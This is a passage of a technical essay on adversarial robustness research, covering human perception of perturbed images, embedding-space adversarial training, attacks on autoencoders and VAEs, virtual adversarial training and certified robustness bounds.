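If an attack changes which digit people see, a model that keeps its original answer is wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made such examples from MNIST images. Their program looked for the most similar image of another digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of human evaluators chose the same new label.

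At ε = 0.3, the standard radius, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the human editor on 26%. At ε = 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the editor on 88%. These results are consistent with Goodfellow's slides, which compared images already in the dataset. An attacker can also use in-between images that MNIST doesn't contain, such as a faint 3 that people read as a 5.

Tramèr and colleagues then tried their images on a certified network, whose makers had proved that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's images at ε = 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label stays correct after the change.

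Robust training made this problem worse. Among the images at ε = 0.3 that had changed people's answers, an undefended network matched their new answers on 33% and a PGD-trained network on none. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about twenty such images, but the pattern was the same at ε = 0.4, where the figures were 51% and 16%. MNIST images vary so little that a network can rely on features such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 and is hard to alter with small changes but isn't what makes a digit an 8.

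These problems are hard to fix fully with a better measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues proved that an ideal measure, which always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Shrinking ε helps, but even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than an undefended network.

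The problem also appears at the benchmark radius on CIFAR-10. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the network that leads RobustBench. AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label those attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. On 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

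If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%. The network is 17 points below that level and 26 points below perfect accuracy. Without the invalid images, its accuracy rises to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from hundreds of training runs and found that robust accuracy should level off near 90%. The agreement is encouraging, but three raters from the research team are weak evidence for a human limit. The 2025 note on self-ensembles reports a similar result on CIFAR-100, where successful attacks within 8/255 "not infrequently" also changed what people saw.

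### Can small perturbations sway people?

How much a perturbation affects people depends greatly on the network used to make it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people perturbed photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations made with an ordinary network had very little effect. Those made with an adversarially trained network, with the same ℓ2 limit of 30, changed about 90% of people's answers. When a perturbation was aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

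The ℓ2 norm of 30 that Gaziv and colleagues call low is about five times the largest possible inside the 4/255 box. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, would change every input value by about 20 grey levels. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the ImageNet benchmark.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested changes of 2 to 16 grey levels. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, perturbed towards different classes such as cat and truck, and chose, with no time limit, the one that looked more like a cat. At ε = 2, people chose the image perturbed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. With hundreds of participants, the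 effect on people is statistically reliable, but it is tiny. When people classified single images, they made relatively few errors even at ε = 16.

Forced choices like this can exaggerate how much people and machines agree. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate a machine's label, even for images resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* counters that much of the agreement came from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. Agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for such factors. Veerabadran and colleagues guarded against this by asking about both classes for the same pair of images, and people's choices changed with the question.

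*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and Lapid, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a robust network can replace human judges in deciding when a perturbation has changed the label. The study compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with 60 people, using images designed to make other models disagree. The classifiers predicted people's choices better than chance but less well than the majority view of other participants did. The same was true of 17 more models from RobustBench.

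### Balls around embeddings

Text has no counterpart to a small change in a pixel. A word can't move 1% of the way towards another word, and replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. But a language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its layers turn these into further lists, the hidden activations. Developers can put a ball around either one during training. For embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the inner problem becomes

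maximise J(θ, e₁ + δ₁, …, eₙ + δₙ, y) subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i

where y is the response the model should give, such as a refusal. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, so sign steps and PGD work as they do on images.

This ball is a training tool that replaces a slow search over possible wordings. It doesn't describe a real attacker, since someone typing into a chatbot can't enter a perturbed embedding, and most points in the ball don't correspond to any text. A model that is robust inside the ball is protected against a particular rewording only if the new embeddings fall within ε of the old ones.

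Choosing ε is also harder than for images, because nobody can look at a perturbed embedding and judge whether its meaning has survived, and because the scale of the activations can change during training. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that when they applied their method to hidden layers, networks whose hidden units had no upper limit made their activations very large. If a typical activation grows from 1 to 10, a perturbation of 0.1 goes from 10% of its size to 1%, and the network looks more robust without having learned anything useful.

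Szegedy and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2013 because the outputs of their sigmoid units can't grow beyond 1. Goodfellow and colleagues tried rotating the activations instead of adding to them, which solved the problem but improved the network less, and concluded that perturbing the input was usually better. Developers can't perturb text by a small amount, so they perturb the embeddings or activations instead, and need to set ε relative to the size of these or keep that size fixed.

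## 2016 to 2018: first attacks on reconstructions

An autoencoder outputs an image instead of a label. Its encoder compresses the input x to a list of numbers, the latent code z, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction f(x) as close as possible to x, often by minimising the squared distance ‖f(x) − x‖². The code is usually much shorter than the image, so the autoencoder can't just copy its input and has to learn what typical images look like.

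*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) gives a motive for attacking a model used to compress images. In its hypothetical scenario, a sender and a receiver save bandwidth by exchanging only codes. The attacker puts a perturbed picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender encodes it, and the receiver's decoder turns the code into an image of a request to pay money into the attacker's account. The attacker needs the decoder to produce this particular image, so slightly blurring the kitten would not be enough.

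### Variational autoencoders

Most of the early attacks were on variational autoencoders, or VAEs. For each number in the code, a VAE's encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. To reconstruct the image, the VAE draws a random number r from the standard normal distribution, sets z = μ + σr, and decodes the result. Training minimises

reconstruction error + KL(encoder's distribution, standard normal)

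The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when they are the same. For two normal distributions it equals

log(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½

and for a code of several independent numbers the terms add up. If both standard deviations are 1, this is half the squared difference between the means. If both are 0.1, the same difference counts a hundred times as much.

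The KL term in the training loss keeps the codes of real images close to a standard normal distribution. Decoding a random code from that distribution can therefore produce a new, plausible image, which is why VAEs count as generative models.

### No label and no boundary

A reconstruction is an image rather than a class label, so the misdirection objective has to measure its distance from some image. The table gives three natural choices and their gradients at the clean image. A is the Jacobian of f at x. Its entry Aᵢⱼ is the rate at which output pixel i rises as input pixel j gets brighter, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.

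| Aim | Objective | Gradient at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the clean reconstruction | maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² | 0 |
| Away from the clean image | maximise ‖f(x + δ) − x‖² | 2Aᵀ(f(x) − x) |
| Towards a target image t | minimise ‖f(x + δ) − t‖² | 2Aᵀ(f(x) − t) |

FGSM fails on the first objective. The distance is zero at δ = 0 and can't be negative, so the clean image is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. FGSM therefore returns the image unchanged. This can also happen with a very confident classifier, but in that case the gradient is zero because of rounding.

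The second objective is the training loss, with the clean image as a fixed reference. Its gradient depends on the reconstruction error f(x) − x, which training has made small. FGSM still takes a full step, but the direction depends on the autoencoder's error on that image. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds everything 5% too dark, so a uniform grey of 0.2 comes out as 0.19. FGSM will darken the input, since that increases the error at first. With ε = 0.5, the input becomes black and the error per pixel reaches 0.2. Brightening the input by 0.5 would have given a reconstruction of 0.665 and an error of 0.465.

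*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) describes the same difficulty for regression, the general task of predicting numbers instead of classes. Regression has "no natural margin" for an attacker to cross, and the gradient is close to zero when the model's output is close to the correct one.

Only the third objective has a gradient that training doesn't remove. But the target is usually a very different image, and a single step relies on the gradient at the clean image staying the same all the way to the target.

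### Four pixels

A small linear autoencoder shows how much harder a reconstruction can be to attack than a label. Its images have four pixels, and its code is a single number, c = u·x, where u = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The reconstruction is c·u. If every pixel of the clean image is 0.2, then c is 0.4, the reconstruction is perfect, and both untargeted gradients in the table are zero.

Suppose a classifier takes the same code c as input and labels the image "bright" when c is above 0.5. Its logit for "bright" relative to "dark" is 40(c − 0.5). Raising every pixel by ε raises c by 2ε.

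| ε | Code c | Logit | Probability of "bright" | Each reconstructed pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.025 | 0.45 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.225 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.075 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 44 | 1.00 | 0.8 |

The label flips as soon as ε passes 0.05, when the reconstruction is only slightly lighter than before. To make the autoencoder rebuild an image of 0.8s, the attacker must raise the code c to 1.6. This takes an ε of at least 0.6, because c can't rise by more than 2ε. At an ε of 0.6, the attacked input is the target image itself. Other inputs have the same code, such as (1, 1, 1, 0.2), but that one changes three pixels by 0.8.

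A deep autoencoder can be easier to attack than this linear one. In the linear autoencoder, the change in the output is never larger than the change in the input, measured in ℓ2, whereas a deep network may turn some small input changes into large output changes.

### The next term

When the gradient is zero, the next term in the approximation decides which perturbation is best. For a small δ, f(x + δ) is roughly f(x) + Aδ, so

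‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ ‖Aδ‖²

An attacker who wants the largest output change therefore looks for the δ that A stretches most. Balda and colleagues derive this δ for two limits. In an ℓ2 ball, it is ε times the top singular vector of A, the unit vector that A makes longest. If A multiplies that vector's length by s, the squared distance between the original and perturbed outputs is about ε²s². Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker puts the whole change on the pixel whose column in A is longest.

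In the max-norm box, the best δ is at a corner, as it was for FGSM, but finding the corner is much harder. FGSM can choose each pixel's sign separately because each pixel adds its own gᵢδᵢ to the loss. ‖Aδ‖² also contains products of two pixels' changes, so the best sign for one pixel depends on the signs of the others. Suppose that

‖Aδ‖² = (δ₁ − δ₂)² + (δ₂ − δ₃)² + (δ₁ − δ₃)²

A pair of pixels contributes most when their perturbations have opposite signs, but at most two of the three pairs can have opposite signs at once. The best corners, such as (ε, −ε, ε), therefore give 8ε². Moving all three pixels the same way gives zero.

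With more pixels, this can become the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, give a short proof:

1. Take any network of points and links, and give A one column per point and one row per link.
2. In each row, write 1 for one end of the link, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere.
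3. At a corner of the box with ε = 1, a link adds 4 to ‖Aδ‖² if its ends have opposite signs and 0 if they have the same sign.
4. The largest value of ‖Aδ‖² is therefore four times the largest possible number of links between two groups.

Maximum cut is NP-hard, so the box problem is too. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than √(2/π), or about 80%, of the greatest length, and an algorithm by Nesterov reaches that limit. Briët, Regev and Saket (2014) proved the limit in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem*, using an equivalent problem that bounds the input's ℓ2 norm and maximizes the output's ℓ1 norm.

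These results concern the worst-case matrices, and the problem is easy for some others. When A has no negative entries, as in the four-pixel example, the attacker can raise every pixel. An attacker also doesn't need to find the best corner. The proofs rule out a general formula as exact and as quick to compute as FGSM's for a linear loss, but they don't show that autoencoders are hard to attack.

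### Virtual adversarial training

Researchers had already met the zero gradient while working on classifiers. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, wanted to train on attacked images without needing labels. They replaced the correct label with the network's own prediction for the clean image, and looked for the perturbation that changed this prediction most, as measured by KL divergence. That divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so its gradient there is zero as well. An earlier version of the method, *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), solved the problem in the same way:

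1. Choose a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the image a tiny distance ξ along d (they used ξ = 10⁻⁶) and compute the gradient of the divergence there.
3. Scale the gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary.
4. Multiply d by ε to get the perturbation.

At a small displacement ξd from the minimum, the gradient is about ξHd, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Repeatedly multiplying by H, a method called power iteration, turns almost any starting direction towards the leading eigenvector of H, the direction in which the divergence curves most. For the squared distance between reconstructions, H is 2AᵀA, so the same steps lead to the top singular vector of A. The attacker can compute them by backpropagation alone, without storing A.

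One round of steps 2 and 3 was enough in Miyato and colleagues' tests. Their method reduced test error on MNIST to 0.64%, compared with 1.11% for ordinary training, 0.84% for training with random perturbations and 0.79% for adversarial training with a max-norm limit. The gain over random perturbations was larger on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled images, where their method had an error of 14.87% and random perturbations 18.56%.

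The second-order term is the same for v and −v, because both give the same ‖Aδ‖². *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) therefore tries both and keeps the more harmful one. The choice can matter a great deal for larger steps. In the four-pixel example with ε = 0.6, raising every pixel changes the reconstruction by 0.6 per pixel, but lowering every pixel changes it by only 0.2 because the pixels reach black.

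The natural version for a max-norm attack uses the signs of the gradient in step 3, which makes it FGSM from a random start. This finds one of the best corners from almost any start on the three-pixel problem, but it is not guaranteed to do so with thousands of pixels.

### Perturbing numerical outputs

Balda and colleagues tested both ways around the zero gradient. They either took sign steps from random starting points or maximised ‖Aδ‖² directly, with a shortcut for the max-norm box. The shortcut ranks the pixels by the length of their columns in A and raises the first pixel. It then chooses whether to raise or lower each later pixel so that its column reinforces the sum of the earlier ones. This is fast but may miss the best corner, and it requires the whole Jacobian, which has nearly a million rows and a million columns for a colour image of 680 × 480 pixels.

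They averaged the damage over 20 images for each network. Their MNIST autoencoder removed random noise but not a perturbation from the single-step shortcut, which was competitive with iterated attacks. A CIFAR-10 autoencoder withstood changes to one pixel. Changing 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels did much more damage when the attack chose the changes than when they were random.

A network that adds colour to greyscale photographs was far more fragile than the autoencoders, so their resistance to attack doesn't extend to every model that outputs an image. Iterating the attack lowered the output's peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, by more than 10 decibels, which means the squared error rose more than tenfold.

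### Matching the code of another image

The first published attack on autoencoders avoided the zero gradient by choosing a target. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make a model rebuild a completely different image. Their attempts to bring the output close to the target directly only blurred the reconstruction, so they attacked the code instead:

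minimise Δ(z_a, z_t) + C‖δ‖ over legal images

Here z_a is the code of the attacked image and z_t is the target's code. Δ is the KL divergence for VAEs and ℓ2 distance for ordinary autoencoders. If the two codes are identical, the decoder must produce the target's reconstruction. C sets how strongly the attack penalizes large perturbations.

An attack on a classifier can search for the largest C that still flips the label. With no label to flip, Tabacof and colleagues tried 100 values of C, from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰, on each of 25 pairs of original and target images. They did this for MNIST and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For each attack they recorded two distances:

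- **Input distortion:** the ℓ2 length of δ, as a fraction of the distance from the original image to the target.
- **Remaining output distance:** how far the reconstruction is from the target. It is 1 with no attack, and 0 when the reconstruction is as close as the model's own reconstruction of the target.

"Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders" (2016) found that the reconstruction approached the target roughly in proportion to the distortion of the input, until the latent codes matched and the curve flattened. The researchers had hoped that at some point a little more distortion would suddenly produce the target. Perturbations as small as those that fool classifiers left the reconstruction essentially unchanged. With a hand-picked C (the weight on distortion size in the attack's objective), some attacked images still resembled the original while their reconstructions resembled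 the target. MNIST models resisted much better than SVHN models, and VAEs slightly better than ordinary autoencoders.

Tabacof and colleagues found a max-norm limit "too restrictive", since the reconstructions it allowed looked too different from the targets. This makes sense for digits, because turning one digit into another means making some black pixels white, and a small max-norm limit prevents large changes to any pixel, even if only a few change.

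When they ran the same kind of test on classifiers, the probability of the target class jumped suddenly as distortion increased, but its logit rose almost linearly. They concluded that classifiers and autoencoders both respond to attacks in proportion to the distortion, and that softmax makes classifiers easier to fool by turning small changes in the logits into large changes in probability.

The first half of that conclusion fits their plots, but the second is doubtful. Softmax never changes which class has the highest score, so it can't make the label flip at a smaller ε. In the four-pixel example, removing softmax would remove the jump in probability, but the label would still change at ε = 0.05. The classifier is easier to fool because its logit starts close to a boundary, while the reconstruction has to change much more before the attack succeeds.

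### Three routes to a wrong reconstruction

Kos and colleagues compared three targeted attacks, mostly on VAE-GANs. A VAE-GAN is a VAE whose decoder also learns from a second network, which tries to tell its output from real images. This gives sharper reconstructions. The attacks used different objectives:

- **Classifier attack:** train a classifier on the codes, then perturb the image until this classifier gives the target label.
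- **Output attack:** minimise the VAE's training loss, with the target's reconstruction as the image to match.
- **Latent attack:** minimise the ℓ2 distance between the attacked image's code and the target's code.

Each attack added λ times the size of the perturbation to its objective and ran an optimiser for the same number of steps. The times below are for making 1,000 attacked images.

| Attack | MNIST: mean ℓ2 change | MNIST: time | SVHN: mean ℓ2 change | SVHN: time |
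|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 s | 1.77 | 274 s |
| Output | 3.68 | 734 s | 2.36 | 895 s |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 s | 2.80 | 242 s |

The output attack is three to four times as slow as the latent attack because it has to run the decoder at every step.

To count successes automatically, they re-encoded each reconstruction and classified the new code. By this test, the classifier attack often failed. On MNIST it fooled the attached classifier almost every time, but when the target was a 4, none of the reconstructions counted as a 4. A classifier can therefore assign a code to the wrong class even when the code doesn't decode to a convincing image of that class.

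The latent and output attacks differed most on SVHN. When both aimed at a zero, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 from the output attack. By the automatic test, 48% to 71% of the latent attack's reconstructions counted as zeros, depending on the original digit, compared with at most about 6% of the output attack's. The latent attack changed the images about 19% more on average, which seems too little to explain the whole difference.

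Kos and colleagues report that the two attacks worked equally well on MNIST. But they print the same success rates for both attacks on all 90 pairs of digits, down to a hundredth of a percentage point. Two different objectives would hardly produce identical rates, so this is probably a copying error. Their other MNIST results for the output attack also show high success rates, so the general claim may well be right.

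The order was reversed on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, where the output attack gave better reconstructions of the target face than the latent attack did, with a smaller mean change (8.98 compared with 9.78). Kos and colleagues still describe the latent attack as consistently the best, but their CelebA results contradict this.

They also tried the fast gradient sign method, but moved most of those results to an appendix because slower optimisation worked much better. In one test, they perturbed 100 MNIST digits with an untargeted sign step on the VAE's training loss. None of the VAE's reconstructions changed to another digit, and only two of the VAE-GAN's did, a 6 that became a 0 and a 9 that became a 4.

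The zero-gradient argument predicts that failure, since a step on the training loss has little to follow except the reconstruction error. The failure doesn't confirm the argument, because the VAE's loss also includes the KL term and a single step could fail for other reasons. A sign step on the attached classifier's loss doesn't rely on the reconstruction error. Kos and colleagues show examples of the resulting reconstructions but give no success rates.

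### One score for the whole trade-off

*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) reduced the earlier plots of input distortion against remaining output distance to a single score. The score is the area under a curve drawn through the results for all values of C, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It is low when a little distortion brings the output close to the target, so a higher score means more resistance to that attack.

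The four-pixel autoencoder would score 0.5, because its curve falls in a straight line from no progress at zero distortion to the target at full distortion. If the line instead reaches the target at a fraction h of full distortion and then stays flat, the area under it is h/2. A score of 0.19 on such a curve would correspond to changing the input by 38% of the distance to the target.

They attacked 20 pairs of images from each dataset with 51 values of C. To allow for the randomness of VAEs, they averaged 128 attacks for each point on a curve. The output attack minimised ℓ2 distance to the target image, and the latent attack minimised KL divergence between codes. Besides fully connected and convolutional VAEs, they tested DRAW, a VAE that builds up its image over several steps. DRAW's attention mechanism lets it concentrate on one part of the image at each step. These are the scores multiplied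 by 100, with the latent attack first and the output attack second:

| Model | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 27 / 35 | 19 / 19 | 31 / 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 35 / 56 | 18 / 19 | 28 / 24 |
| DRAW without attention, 1 step | 27 / 38 | 9 / 13 | 21 / 31 |
| DRAW without attention, 16 steps | 71 / 29 | 74 / 21 | 81 / 29 |
| DRAW with attention, 1 step | 35 / 48 | 27 / 27 | 36 / 35 |
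| DRAW with attention, 16 steps | 91 / 69 | 96 / 34 | 97 / 40 |

The 16-step versions of DRAW look almost immune to the latent attack. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues credit both the repeated steps and the attention mechanism, but the output attack overcomes most of this resistance. Without attention, 16-step DRAW scores 21 to 29 under the output attack, about the same as an ordinary VAE, so the repeated steps alone gave little real protection. Gradient masking in classifiers is misleading in the same way, because a weak attack makes a model look strong. DRAW with both repeated steps and attention is still harder to attack, especially on MNIST.

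Even the ordinary VAEs were harder to attack than classifiers. No attack made them reconstruct the target well without visibly distorting the input. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues describe CelebA as the hardest dataset to attack, though their average over all models and both attacks is higher for MNIST (47) than for CelebA (40) or SVHN (31).

### Does attacking the output work?

The three papers seem to disagree about the output attack. Tabacof and colleagues got only blurry results with it. Kos and colleagues replied that the attack sounded similar to their own, which they had found very successful, and noted that the earlier paper didn't explain its exact setting. In the 2018 paper, the output attack did worse than the latent attack on some models and far better on others.

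Much of the disagreement comes from how each paper defines success. If an output attack produces the exact average of the original and target images, it has halved the distance to the target and scores well on the area measure. But a viewer sees two faint digits on top of each other, and Kos and colleagues would count it as a failure. Output attacks minimise pixel distance, which favours such blends. A successful latent attack is more likely to end at a recognisable digit, because it targets the code of a real image. This would explain why the two attacks tied on SVHN in 2018, at 19 each for the fully connected VAE, even though in 2017 one produced 85 convincing zeros and the other 5. The models and optimisers also differed, so this explanation is likely but untested.

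The weight on the perturbation also matters. On SVHN, Kos and colleagues used λ = 10 for both attacks, although a distance between codes and a loss over thousands of pixels are on different scales. The same λ can be mild for one attack and severe for the other. On CelebA, they tried a range of values, and the output attack performed better. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tested 51 values of C, which makes their comparison fairer in this respect.

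Imperfect optimisation explains some of the remaining differences. A perfect output attack minimises pixel distance to the target, so at any given distortion it could never end up further away by that measure than a latent attack. Yet on MNIST the latent attack did better against the fully connected VAE, scoring 27 to the output attack's 35. The output attack must have missed better perturbations, perhaps because its gradient has to pass through the decoder as well as the encoder. On DRAW with 16 steps, the latent attack missed better perturbations. Running both attacks therefore gives a more reliable measure of an autoencoder's robustness.

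All of these output and latent attacks also tried to make the model produce one chosen image, which is a demanding goal. An attacker who only wants to ruin the reconstruction may need only to blur it. Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted latent attack, which pushed the code as far as possible from its clean value. It usually failed to produce a reasonable adversarial example, because they set no limit on the perturbation, such as an ε-ball, and the distance between codes could keep growing.

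## 2019 to 2026: robustness of reconstructions without labels

Reconstructions have no labels, so an attacker who only wants to ruin one needs a way to measure the damage, and a defender has to decide how much change is acceptable. With a classifier, the label settles both questions. The first researchers to defend autoencoders still tested whether an attack could produce its chosen target image, and one of their own examples shows why that test isn't enough.

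### Training VAEs to resist a target

In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) argued that VAEs are vulnerable because the outputs of both the encoder and the decoder can change abruptly. A small change to the image can move its code a long way, and a small change to the code can transform the decoded image. An encoder that adds almost no noise can work like a lookup table, where neighbouring codes belong to unrelated images. With more noise, the codes of different images overlap, so the decoder has to give similar codes similar reconstructions.

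To increase the overlap, they borrowed a penalty from research on disentangled codes, in which each number should describe one property of the image, such as hair colour. The penalty grows when the numbers in the code depend on one another, and a weight β sets its strength. A VAE trained with this penalty is called a β-TCVAE. Its reconstructions become less faithful as β grows, so they also built the Seatbelt-VAE, which has several layers of codes that all feed the decoder.

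Every model was attacked 500 times with each of three types of attack. On pictures of chairs and 3D faces, the final value of the loss that the latent attack is meant to minimise was about ten million times higher for Seatbelt-VAEs with the largest β. This overstates the defence's benefit, because the mismatch between the reconstruction and the target, measured by negative log-likelihood, only doubled.

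Tests with classifiers attached to the models are easier to interpret. The attacker picked a target image with a different label and attacked the VAE's latent code. Each table cell gives the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack.

| Classifier's input | Ordinary VAE | β-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN reconstructions | 67% → 13% | 64% → 36% | 67% → 41% |
| SVHN codes | 72% → 15% | 69% → 46% | 78% → 57% |
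| CIFAR-10 reconstructions | 44% → 7% | 42% → 32% | 41% → 34% |
| CIFAR-10 codes | 57% → 16% | 49% → 26% | 48% → 39% |

In one example, the attack tried to make the models reconstruct a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman as the magazine editor Anna Wintour. The ordinary VAE's output looked substantially like Wintour, while the Seatbelt-VAE's still looked like Jackman. The β-TCVAE's output didn't look like Wintour, so the targeted attack failed, but the output was too poor a reconstruction of Jackman to rely on.

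### A tolerance in place of a label

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, dropped the target. In their definition, a model f is r-robust to a perturbation δ of the image x if

P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ r) > ½

The definition needs a probability because a VAE's codes are random. In it, f(x) is the reconstruction from the mean code, without noise. The distance r serves as a decision boundary, since a reconstruction counts as right if it falls within r and wrong otherwise.

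The input margin R(x) is the largest distance such that the model is r-robust to every shorter perturbation. This definition involves two balls, one around the image that contains the attacker's perturbed inputs and one around the reconstruction that the defender wants the model's outputs to stay within.

The definition doesn't specify how to choose r. Camuto and colleagues used r = 4 in several MNIST tests, but Goodfellow's slides include a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2. At r = 4, a reconstruction could therefore turn into another digit and still count as robust.

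They also derived an approximate lower bound on the margin:

R(x) ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation in the code, and p is the probability that a reconstruction of the clean image falls within r. J is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If σ_min = 0.1, p = 0.9 and ‖J‖ = 0.5, the margin is at least 0.1 × 1.28 / 0.5 ≈ 0.26.

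The proof uses randomised smoothing, with the noise in the code instead of the image, and treats the inside and outside of the r-ball as two classes. The code can safely move up to σ_min·Φ⁻¹(p), and dividing by ‖J‖ turns that into a distance between images. This last step treats the encoder as linear, so the bound is only approximate. The proof also assumes that an attack changes only the means of the code. When Camuto and colleagues attacked 25 images on each VAE, most of the damage did come through the means.

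Noise widens the margin by raising σ_min, but it also scatters the reconstructions, which lowers p, and there is no margin once p drops below ½. Up to a point, the first effect is larger. Adding a constant of up to 1 to the standard deviations of MNIST models widened their measured margins. Raising β in a β-VAE, where β weights the whole KL term, also widened them, because it made the encoder noisier and its Jacobian smaller. When β was too large, the reconstructions were so poor that the model was never r-robust.

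An attacker may instead tamper with the code itself, for instance while a sender transmits it. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, ran PGD on the codes and found deterministic autoencoders more robust than VAEs. They also saw signs that disentangling reduces this kind of robustness, so a defence against perturbed images may work poorly against perturbed codes.

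### Maximum damage

To measure margins, Camuto and colleagues introduced the maximum-damage attack. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, write it with an explicit budget:

maximise ‖g(z′) − g(z)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ c

Here g is the decoder, z and z′ are the codes of the clean and attacked images, and c is the radius of the ε-ball. Camuto and colleagues describe the attack as moving the reconstruction away from the original image, but their formula also measures distance from the clean reconstruction.

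For a deterministic autoencoder, this objective has a zero gradient at the clean image. A VAE's random draws happen to avoid this problem because they usually make z and z′ differ even at δ = 0. The distance is then nonzero and normally has a gradient to follow, though the direction of the first step depends on the draws.

As with PGD on classifiers, a failed attack does not prove that a model is robust. Barrett and colleagues wanted a guarantee of robustness that a developer could set before training, so they limited the Lipschitz constants of the networks. If a network has Lipschitz constant M, the ℓ2 distance between two outputs is at most M times the distance between their inputs. To enforce the limit, they kept each layer's weight matrix from lengthening any vector, used an activation that only sorts its inputs, and multiplied each layer by a fixed factor.

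Suppose the decoder has constant a, the encoder's mean has constant b, and the code's standard deviations σ are fixed. Then the reconstruction stays within r with probability above q for every perturbation shorter than

√((1 − q)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b

and this holds for every image. A second formula sometimes gives a larger radius. With r = 8, q = ½ and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, which Barrett and colleagues used on MNIST, the radius is about 0.22 if both constants are 5 and 0.05 if both are 10.

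I don't think this protects much. Kos and colleagues' latent attack changed an average MNIST image by 2.96, and the guaranteed radius is a small fraction of that. The value r = 8 is also more than twice the distance between that 7 and 9. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often loose, and they measured larger margins with maximum-damage attacks. They found constants between about 5 and 10 useful, because smaller ones spoiled the reconstructions and larger ones left the model about as vulnerable as an ordinary VAE.

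### Medical scans

Researchers in medical imaging had meanwhile faced the same question with more at stake. An MRI scanner measures Fourier coefficients of an image, and measuring fewer of them makes the scan faster. In the simplest model, the measurements are y = Ax, where x is the image and A has fewer rows than x has pixels. Many images fit the same measurements, so an algorithm has to choose one. Compressed sensing picks an image that is simple in a precise mathematical sense, while a neural network learns how to choose from earlier scans.

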